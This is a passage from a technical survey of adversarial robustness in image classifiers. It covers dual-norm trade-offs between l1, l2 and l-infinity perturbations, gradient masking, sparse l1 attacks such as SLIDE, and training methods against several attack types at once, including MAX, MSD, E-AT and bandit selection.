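The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. A linear classifier therefore resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks if the sum of its absolute weights is small compared with its margin, and $\ell_1$ attacks if its largest absolute weight is.

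One linear score on CIFAR-10 images gives all 3,072 values a weight of 0.01. Another gives twelve values a weight of 0.16 and the rest a weight of zero. Both weight vectors have the same Euclidean length, 0.55. The table shows the largest change each attacker can cause in each score at the usual budgets.

| Weights | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
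| 12 weights of 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.92 |

If both classifiers have a margin of 0.5, each resists one of the two outer attackers and fails against the other. Training pushes the weights towards one of these extremes. Adversarial training for $\ell_\infty$ penalises $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which a classifier can reduce by dropping many weakly informative pixels and relying on a few strong ones. Training for $\ell_1$ penalises the largest absolute weight, which favours spreading the decision over many pixels. Tramèr and Boneh credit Demontis and colleagues (2016) with showing this trade-off for linear classifiers.

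The $\ell_2$ attacker falls between the other two. Since $\sum_i w_i^2$ is at most $\max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i|$,

$$\|w\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|w\|_1 \, \|w\|_\infty}.$$

At the CIFAR-10 budgets, the $\ell_2$ attacker can therefore change a linear score by at most 0.82 times the geometric mean of the changes the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attackers can make, so a linear classifier that withstands both of them also withstands the $\ell_2$ attacker. Real networks are not linear, but their measured accuracies are consistent with this. The networks trained for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ all kept more than 60% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack.

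### Two attacks that exclude each other

A linear classifier might fail only because it is too simple. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data the conflict affects every classifier, however complicated. They used a distribution that Tsipras and colleagues had introduced to study the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Each example has a label $y = \pm 1$, one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

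$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The weak features are independent of one another, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $x_0$ has the right sign 95% of the time. Each weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of $\pm 300$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

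Suppose one attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ and another has an $\ell_1$ budget of 2. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move the sum of the weak features by 600 but can hardly change $x_0$. The $\ell_1$ attacker can move that sum by only 2, but the same budget is enough to change $x_0$ from $1$ to $-1$.

| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.06 | $\ell_1$ budget 2 |
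|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which norm limits the attacker's perturbation. Reversing $x_0$ takes a perturbation of size 2 in any of these norms. Reversing the averages of all the weak features takes one of size 0.06 in $\ell_\infty$, 6 in $\ell_2$ and 600 in $\ell_1$.

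A better way of combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help at these budgets. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature of a class $+1$ example, the weak features look like class $-1$, while $x_0$ still looks like class $+1$. If the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses the sign of $x_0$ in a class $-1$ example, $x_0$ again looks like class $+1$ and the weak features look like class $-1$. The two altered examples follow exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any label that is right for one is wrong for the other.

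The same holds with the classes swapped, so any classifier's accuracies under these two particular attacks add up to exactly 100%. An attacker who looks for the worst perturbation can only lower them. Writing $\mathrm{Err}_p(f)$ for the error rate of a classifier $f$ under the worst $\ell_p$ perturbation within these budgets,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Err}_\infty(f) + \mathrm{Err}_1(f)\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } f.$$

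No classifier has a lower average error than the one half reached by ignoring the input and always answering $+1$. Tramèr and Boneh call pairs of perturbation types with this property mutually exclusive perturbations. Their argument extends to the other pairs of dual norms, except $\ell_2$ with itself.

Whether robustness to one perturbation type excludes robustness to the other depends on the attacker's budgets. Tramèr and Boneh give another setting, with $\alpha = 2$ and an $x_0$ that matches the label 97.7% of the time. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker has a budget of only $1.5\eta$, and the $\ell_1$ attacker has a budget of 3. One classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy in this setting even when the attacker may choose either type. It adds the weak features to a fixed multiple of the sign of $x_0$, so an $\ell_1$ attacker who has reversed that sign gains nothing by pushing $x_0$ further. No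 linear classifier can achieve this robustness.

### Noise and rotations

A second theorem covers $\ell_\infty$ noise together with rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let $x_0$ vary around $y$ with a standard deviation of $1/\alpha$. Because the weak features all have the same distribution, a rotation or shift affects the classifier only by moving $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. For shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, $N = 7 \times 7 = 49$.

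A classifier can resist these movements by ignoring all $N$ positions and adding up the weak features elsewhere, but $\ell_\infty$ noise then makes it fail. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ resists the noise, but a small shift can hide $x_0$ among weak features that vary just as much. As $N$ grows, a shifted example of one class looks more like an example of the other. The average error over the two attacks is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$.

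That bound gives no figure for a particular $N$, so Tramèr and Boneh estimated one by simulation. With $\alpha = 2$, $N = 49$ and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% against the noise and another does against the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two.

### From the toy distribution to photographs

The proofs require the attacks to make examples of different classes indistinguishable, even to a perfect observer. Photographs don't seem to meet that condition. People can label both a frog with a faint $\ell_\infty$ perturbation and a truck with a dozen bright specks, and the theorems don't rule out a classifier that can too.

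The CIFAR-10 accuracies are also too high for robustness to the two perturbation types to be mutually exclusive. The network trained on $\ell_1$ attacks kept 66.2% accuracy under those attacks and 53.4% under $\ell_\infty$ noise. These add up to 119.6%, while mutual exclusion would limit the sum to 100%. Both figures are upper bounds, but better attacks would have to lower the sum by almost 20 points to reach that limit.

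Some networks come much closer to robustness against every perturbation type. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tuned pretrained networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 4/255, then tested them on types they had not trained on, which were $\ell_1$ with a budget of 75, $\ell_2$ with a budget of 2, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. On two of the six tasks, one using photographs of objects and the other satellite images, the best network kept more than 80% accuracy on every type. The $\ell_1$ budget was nearly twice the one under which half of the ImageNet networks above collapsed. Both tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet, which probably helps because an attacker has fewer wrong labels within reach.

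The same study ranked 80 combinations of pretrained network and training loss under each type of perturbation. The average rank correlation between types, counting clean images as one of them, was 0.80, and it was higher for large networks (0.85) than for small ones (0.61). This is weaker evidence than the two successes, because it shows only that networks that do better than others under $\ell_\infty$ tend to do better under $\ell_1$ too. The correlation would be just as high if every network lost 50 points of accuracy in going from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_1$. The networks also varied a great deal in general quality, and a better network tends to do better on everything.

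Tramèr and Boneh suggest that current networks rely on superficial statistics of the data, which share some properties with the features in their toy distribution, though they don't claim that this distribution describes photographs. If so, the conflict comes from the features that networks learn, and a network that learned other features could avoid it.

### Threshold filters on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and reported that it also withstood $\ell_2$ attacks computed with PGD. As Tramèr and Boneh recount, Schott and colleagues (2018) then attacked the network with methods that need no gradients and found it no more robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations than an undefended network, and sometimes less.

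The discrepancy comes from the three threshold filters in its first layer, which have roughly these forms:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6\,(x - 0.3)), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34\,(x - 0.3)), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86\,(x - 0.7))$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel past these thresholds, so the loss stays smooth, though rather flat, and PGD can follow its gradient.

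An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 can instead turn four background pixels fully white, which raises the second filter's output at each of them from 0 to 0.94. But at the original image, the slope of these filters is zero for every black pixel, so the gradient doesn't show which four pixels to choose. As the attacker raises a pixel's value, the loss hardly changes until the value passes 0.3, and then the loss rises abruptly. This effect, called gradient masking, was an unintended by-product of training against another norm.

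Tramèr and Boneh trained their own MNIST networks and attacked each one with and without gradients, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 10. SLIDE is their gradient attack for $\ell_1$. The Pointwise Attack and the Boundary Attack use only the network's predicted labels.

| Training | $\ell_2$: PGD | $\ell_2$: Boundary Attack | $\ell_1$: SLIDE | $\ell_1$: Pointwise Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
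| Ordinary | 11.0% | 31.0% | 13.0% | 72.1% |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 66.9% | 15.0% |
| Against $\ell_2$ | 74.7% | 81.7% | 70.4% | 89.7% |
| Against $\ell_1$ | 53.0% | 69.7% | 78.6% | 91.6% |

The gradient attacks are stronger than the others on three of the networks, as expected, but weaker on the $\ell_\infty$-trained network. If an image counts as robust only when every attack of a given type fails on it, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network is robust on 11.3% of images under $\ell_2$ attacks and 12.1% under $\ell_1$ attacks, compared with 8.5% and 12.4% for the ordinary network. Training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations therefore gave almost no protection against the other two types.

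The $\ell_\infty$-trained network also scores better against $\ell_2$ PGD than the one trained on $\ell_2$ PGD. So the $\ell_2$-trained network could have reached a lower training loss by learning thresholds, and it is robust only because training happened to settle on a solution with a higher loss.

Li and colleagues had blamed the failure of gradient attacks on the network's small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that this doesn't explain why gradient attacks work well under $\ell_\infty$, where the gradients are just as small. They also consider it unfair to call the network overfitted, as some researchers had, because it does what its designers trained it to do.

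Gradient masking does not explain the CIFAR-10 result. SLIDE, which uses gradients, cut the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack cut it only to 52.7%, so the network's gradients were still useful for finding adversarial examples for many images.

### Building an $\ell_1$ attack

These measurements need a good $\ell_1$ attack, and textbook PGD is a poor one. The steepest step under $\ell_1$ changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. This increases the loss most per unit of budget, as in the linear case, but 20 steps can alter at most 20 values. If the attack keeps choosing the same value, much of the run is wasted.

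A step that changes every value equally has the opposite fault. To a first approximation, each unit of budget raises the loss by the average size of the gradient over the values changed, which is small because most entries of a gradient are small. Projection then removes much of what the step added. To return a perturbation to the $\ell_1$ ball, the attacker subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry and sets to zero any that would change sign. With a budget of 0.9, the perturbation $(0.6, 0.5, 0.1)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.4, 0)$.

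At each step, SLIDE, short for sparse $\ell_1$ descent, changes only the values whose gradients rank in the top few per cent, all by the same amount. With a cutoff at the 99th percentile, that is about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. It skips values already at 0 or 1 that the gradient would push out of that range. EAD, a slower attack that adapts the Carlini–Wagner method to $\ell_1$, cut the accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network to 17.6%, and SLIDE came within two percentage points of that.

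When trained on SLIDE with a fixed cutoff, the network overfitted to perturbations of that sparsity and did not become robust to $\ell_1$ attacks in general. Tramèr and Boneh solved this by drawing the cutoff at random between the 80th and 99.5th percentiles for each attack.

The $\ell_1$ version of APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in "Mind the Box", also takes sparse steps but adjusts their sparsity during the run. It projects exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the $\ell_1$ budget and the limits on pixel values, and it does not use momentum. Scionis and colleagues kept all these features when they adapted it to search for the smallest perturbation.

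### How concentrated $\ell_1$ perturbations need to be

Because of these sparse steps, $\ell_1$ attacks usually produce a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks need such large changes. They kept the $\ell_1$ budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any single value, tightening the cap from 1 (no restriction) to 2/255.

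The cap barely protected ordinary networks. For each of 18 combinations of attack, network and image collection, Shirian and colleagues picked the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. All of these caps were 32/255 or lower. At those caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change shrank by 80%. The perturbations also spread out, as their effective support, $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, nearly tripled. This measure equals $k$ for a perturbation that changes $k$ values equally.

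The attack has to stay within the cap while it searches. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it optimised under a cap of 16/255, but on 47% when Shirian and colleagues ran it without the cap and clipped the result afterwards.

Some capped attacks succeeded more often than the uncapped ones. On an ImageNet transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed many adversarial examples. A single run of 100 steps is evidently not enough to measure $\ell_1$ robustness on such a network, and retention figures based on a weak uncapped attack make the capped attack look more effective than it is.

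The cap mattered most on networks trained for $\ell_\infty$. On two of them, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD lost more than 5% of its successes even with a cap of 64/255. The dual-norm argument would predict this, because training for $\ell_\infty$ makes many small changes ineffective, so an $\ell_1$ attacker has to make large changes to the few values that matter most. A cap of 4/255 had little effect on SLIDE on the ImageNet network. But SLIDE had succeeded on only 6.0% of images without a cap, compared with 20.8% for APGD, so its result is weak evidence of how much a strong attacker needs to change individual values.

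These findings may also explain why the $\ell_0$-trained network failed. It had learned to resist large changes to a few values, but an $\ell_1$ attacker can spread the budget over many small changes, which its training did not cover. On ordinary networks, spreading the budget this way barely weakens the attack.

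## Training and testing against several perturbation types

An attacker who can choose between perturbation types will use whichever one works on the image at hand. Average robustness is the mean of a network's robust accuracies under the separate types. Union robustness is its robust accuracy when the attacker may pick the worst type for each image. For $m$ types with allowed sets $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$,

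$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{RA}_j, \qquad \mathrm{RA}_{\text{union}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{j} \min_{\delta \in \Delta_j(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right].$$

The two can be far apart, as an invented example with four images shows.

| Image | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
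| Frog | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Truck | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Ship | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Horse | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The average is 75% and the union is 25%, because each attack fools the classifier on a different image. If all three attacks had fooled it on the frog alone, the single scores would not change, but the union would be 75%. In general, the union score can't exceed the lowest single score, and it can't fall below 100% minus the sum of the error rates.

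### Training on every attack

Tramèr and Boneh derived a training method from each score. Both methods run every attack on every training image. One, AVG, trains on all the resulting images. The other, MAX, trains only on the one with the highest loss, which is the usual min-max objective with a larger set of allowed perturbations. The computation for either method grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

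On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 7.8 in $\ell_1$, MAX reached 61.1% union accuracy and AVG 59.4%. The best network trained on a single perturbation type reached 53.1%. The specialists of the previous section reached 71.0% under $\ell_\infty$ and 66.2% under $\ell_1$. A single network that matched both would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, about five points above MAX.

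The MAX network's average accuracy was 64.1%, only three points above its union accuracy, so it classified just 6% of test images correctly under one attack but not the other. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly under any perturbation. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy in training, so the shortfall arose on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they found no features robust to both attacks.

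### Choosing the worst type at each step

MAX runs each attack to the end before comparing the results. Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent (MSD) instead compares the perturbation types at every step. It takes the steepest step for each of the three norms from the current perturbation, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The three candidates share one gradient computation, so training with MSD takes about twice as long as training on a single type, while MAX and AVG take about three times as long.

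MSD can switch perturbation types partway through, though a switch may undo earlier progress. For example, if every value of a CIFAR-10 image has moved by 8/255, projecting that perturbation onto the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 12 shrinks every change to about 1/255.

The table gives union accuracies from Maini and colleagues' own comparison. The budgets for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ were 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

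| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| MAX | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 47.0% |

Gradient masking explains much of the difference on MNIST. Nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks, and a gradient-free attack caused most of the further drop. The AVG and MAX networks learned threshold filters like those of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network in the previous section, and the MSD network had fewer. MAX was also hard to tune. Only a tenth of the training settings that Maini and colleagues tried for MAX gave more than 40% accuracy, whereas about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%.

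Later work did not reproduce MSD's advantage over MAX on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained networks with both methods and measured 44.0% for MAX and 43.9% for MSD at nearly the same budgets. MAX's poor result in the earlier comparison was therefore probably due to training settings.

### Leaving out the norms in between

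Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, even when the test includes $\ell_2$. The justification is geometric. A perturbation escapes both balls only if some value changes by more than $\epsilon_\infty$ and the changes add up to more than $\epsilon_1$. The shortest such perturbation in Euclidean length changes one value by just over $\epsilon_\infty$ and spreads the rest of the total evenly over the others. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets its length is

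$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \approx 0.22.$$

Any classifier that withstands both types therefore withstands every $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than 0.22, which is less than half the usual budget of 0.5.

For a linear classifier, the protection covers the whole $\ell_2$ budget, as follows from the dual norms in the previous section. If the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls both lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does their convex hull, the set of all points on line segments between them. The largest $\ell_2$ ball inside the hull has a radius of about $\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty} \approx 0.61$.

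The larger radius is only a conjecture for neural networks, because they are not linear. Croce and Hein tested it by training one architecture with several pairs of budgets. They kept the product $\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty$ constant, which fixes the radius inside the hull, while the radius guaranteed by the two balls alone varied from 0.13 to 0.44. All the networks had similar $\ell_2$ robustness, as expected if the hull determines the radius.

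E-AT runs one attack per batch of images, so it takes about as much computation as training against a single perturbation type. It samples the type in proportion to the network's recent error rate under each attack. If the network is wrong on 60% of images under $\ell_1$ attack and 40% under $\ell_\infty$, each batch has a 60% chance of using $\ell_1$.

The method can also quickly extend the robustness of a network that already resists one perturbation type to others. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations for three epochs on CIFAR-10 with each method. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

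| Further training | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| MAX | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

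E-AT never trains on $\ell_2$ attacks, yet its $\ell_2$ accuracy matches that of the methods that do. Its union score is within the run-to-run variation of the MAX and MSD scores, so its advantage over them is shorter training time. Three passes also came close to the best result of full training from random weights, which was 44.0%.

### Comparing scores across budgets

The same repair raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% on a much larger network trained with extra images, but lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. The table compares this result with the earlier ones on CIFAR-10.

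| Result | $\ell_\infty$ budget | $\ell_2$ budget | $\ell_1$ budget | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MAX | 4/255 | not tested | 7.8 | 61.1% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 | 47.0% |
| Croce and Hein, E-AT on a large network | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 51.2% |

The first score is the highest only because its test was much easier. The other two tests are nearly the same, but the networks differ greatly in size and training data, so the four-point gain is weak evidence about the training methods.

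On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 255 for $\ell_1$, and trained for a single pass through the data. The training raised a small transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. The $\ell_1$ budget is more than six times the budget of 40 at which half of the ImageNet networks in the previous section collapsed.

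*S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reports the best union accuracy to date at two further sets of CIFAR-10 budgets. The budgets for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ are 2/255, 0.5 and 12 in the first set, and 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in the second. In both sets, the $\ell_2$ budget is larger than the radius of the largest $\ell_2$ ball that fits inside the convex hull of the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls, which is 0.31 for the first set and 0.61 for the second. Training on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ alone would therefore probably not be enough for either test.

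### Attacks that mix types

Union robustness assumes that the attacker uses one perturbation type per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested networks trained with MAX against attackers who combine two types on the same image, using a share $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other. With $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the attacker can rotate the picture by up to 15 degrees instead of 30, shift it by up to half the usual maximum, and add noise at half strength.

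| Images and types | One type per image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ with rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ with rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

In theory, mixing two norms should add little to an attack. If the full $\ell_\infty$ budget can lower a linear score by $a$ and the full $\ell_1$ budget by $b$, a mixture that uses a fraction $\beta$ of the first budget and $1-\beta$ of the second lowers it by at most $\beta a + (1-\beta) b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. The mixtures fill exactly the convex hull of the two balls, and a linear classifier that withstands both types of perturbation also withstands everything in that hull. The three-point drop suggests that the CIFAR-10 network is close to linear in this sense, but not exactly linear. Part of the drop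 may also come from the extra searching.

Rotations and shifts don't follow this rule, because their effect isn't proportional to their budget. In the toy distribution of the previous section, they lower the classifier's score by moving the one strong feature to a position where it gets less weight. An attacker may achieve most of this effect with only a few positions to choose from. Suppose that noise at full strength lowers the score by 1.0, the full range of movements by 0.9 and half that range by 0.7. Combining half-strength noise with half the range of movements then lowers it by $0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2$, more than either attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the mixed attack is strictly stronger against linear classifiers on this distribution, provided that all the weights are positive and the strong feature has the largest weight.

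Attacks on non-linear classifiers can be stronger when they mix norms. Tramèr and Boneh describe a setting in which some classifier withstands $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks when the attacker must choose one of them, but no classifier withstands attacks that mix the two.

### Certificates for several norms

The convex hull can also be used to prove robustness. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) used the fact that a ReLU network is linear within a region around each image. They compute the distance from the image to the nearest edge of that region and to the nearest decision boundary, and keep the smaller. Doing this once in $\ell_1$ and once in $\ell_\infty$ gives two radii, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$. The network is linear and its answer is correct within each ball, so the same holds throughout their convex hull. A formula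 then gives a certified radius for every norm in between from $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$.

With $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_\infty = 0.01$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.01} = 0.1$. The two balls alone, without their hull, would guarantee only about 0.02 on an image of CIFAR-10 size. To enlarge the radii, training penalizes any edge or boundary that comes too close to a training image. The resulting networks were the first with useful proofs of robustness for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ at once, but Croce and Hein later wrote that the method works only for small networks and fairly small radii.

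*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) extends certified training to cover $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations together and presents three ways to combine their losses. The training is meant to increase union certified accuracy, the share of images with a valid robustness proof for both norms. This share is a lower bound on union robustness.

### Twenty-one attacks at once

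AVG and MAX become impractical when there are many perturbation types. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained against 21 attacks, including attacks under the three usual norms and simulated fog, snow and blur. They treated the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler's choice of which slot machine to play next.

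Each batch uses one attack. An attack gets a high reward if the network's loss under it has been falling, and if losses under the other attacks fell while it was in use. The method adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln N / N_v}$ so that rarely used attacks are still chosen, where $N$ is the total number of batches and $N_v$ is the number that used attack $v$. After 1,000 batches, an attack used 10 times gets a bonus of 1.18 and one used 100 times gets 0.37.

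The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network after ten more epochs of training. The average gives each of the three norms six times the weight of each of the other attacks. PCGrad computes the gradients for all the attacks and removes the parts that conflict. The times are averages over three image datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Weighted average robustness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 82.9% | 33.5% | none |
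| Random choice (SAT) | 84.6% | 51.4% | 2,387 s |
| E-AT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 2,391 s |
| Bandit | 85.3% | 51.8% | 2,408 s |
| AVG | 84.6% | 51.5% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad | 84.4% | 52.1% | 47,824 s |

On CIFAR-10, the bandit's lead over random choice is 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs, so it hardly matters how the method chooses attacks. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the lead was 1.9 points (57.8% against 55.9%). Choosing one attack per batch cuts the time by about 95%. These averages are also a poor guide to union robustness, which could be far lower with 21 attacks.

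Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an $\ell_\infty$-robust network on one attack at a time and measured how its robustness to the others changed. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of those other attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the losses in robustness were larger than the gains.

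### One type at several budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, use only $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and vary the budget from 0 to 8/255. Because the largest ball contains all the smaller ones, the union score is the score at 8/255. They aim to avoid the loss of clean accuracy caused by training at a large budget. Their network takes the budget as an additional input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal activations, which adds 4.6% more parameters. They vary the budget at random during training.

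The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD.

| Network | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Trained on random budgets, no budget input | 87.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |
| Budget input, set to the true budget | 93.9% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Budget input, always 8/255 | 87.4% | 69.8% | 45.2% |
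| Budget input, always 0 | 93.9% | 44.9% | 11.7% |

The strong results in the fourth row assume that the defender knows how strong each attack will be, which is unrealistic. If the defender wrongly assumes there is no attack, accuracy at 8/255 is 11.7%. The fifth row, where the input never changes, gives a fairer comparison, and that network still beats the one trained at 8/255 at every budget in the table. The gains don't extend to every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger network with the true budget as input scored 21.8% at 8/255, against 39.6% for one trained at that budget.

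### Perturbations never seen in training

Since no training set can include every attack, some tests hold attacks back. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a test from six attacks: $\ell_1$, elastic deformation, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and optimised versions of fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. They run each attack $A$ at six sizes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$ and compare the network with the best accuracy that adversarial training on that very attack achieves:

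$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the network under } A \text{ at } \epsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy after training on } A \text{ at } \epsilon_k}$$

A score of 100 means the network does as well as it would have if its designers had known the attack in advance. The table gives results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for $\ell_\infty$ | Mean UAR over the six held-out attacks |
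|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some robustness carries over to other attacks, since even weak $\ell_\infty$ training triples the mean score. Beyond a certain strength, though, $\ell_\infty$ training improves robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks but reduces it against all the other attacks. Robustness from $\ell_2$ training again carries over better, but even the best network has only about half the robustness that training on each attack would give.

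Another approach is to train against a broader set of changes. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2021, limits how far the attacker can change an image as measured by LPIPS. This distance is computed from a neural network's internal activations and is meant to match how different two images look to people. Croce and Hein compared this method with training against norm-bounded perturbations, using eight unseen attacks on CIFAR-10. Besides five of the kinds above, these included $\ell_0$ perturbations and changes to patches of the image or to a frame around it.

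| Training | $\ell_0$ | Fog | JPEG | Average of eight | Union of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7.3% | 36.0% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| $\ell_1$ | 40.9% | 35.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual | 23.3% | 53.5% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| MAX | 35.1% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 39.5% | 34.8% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

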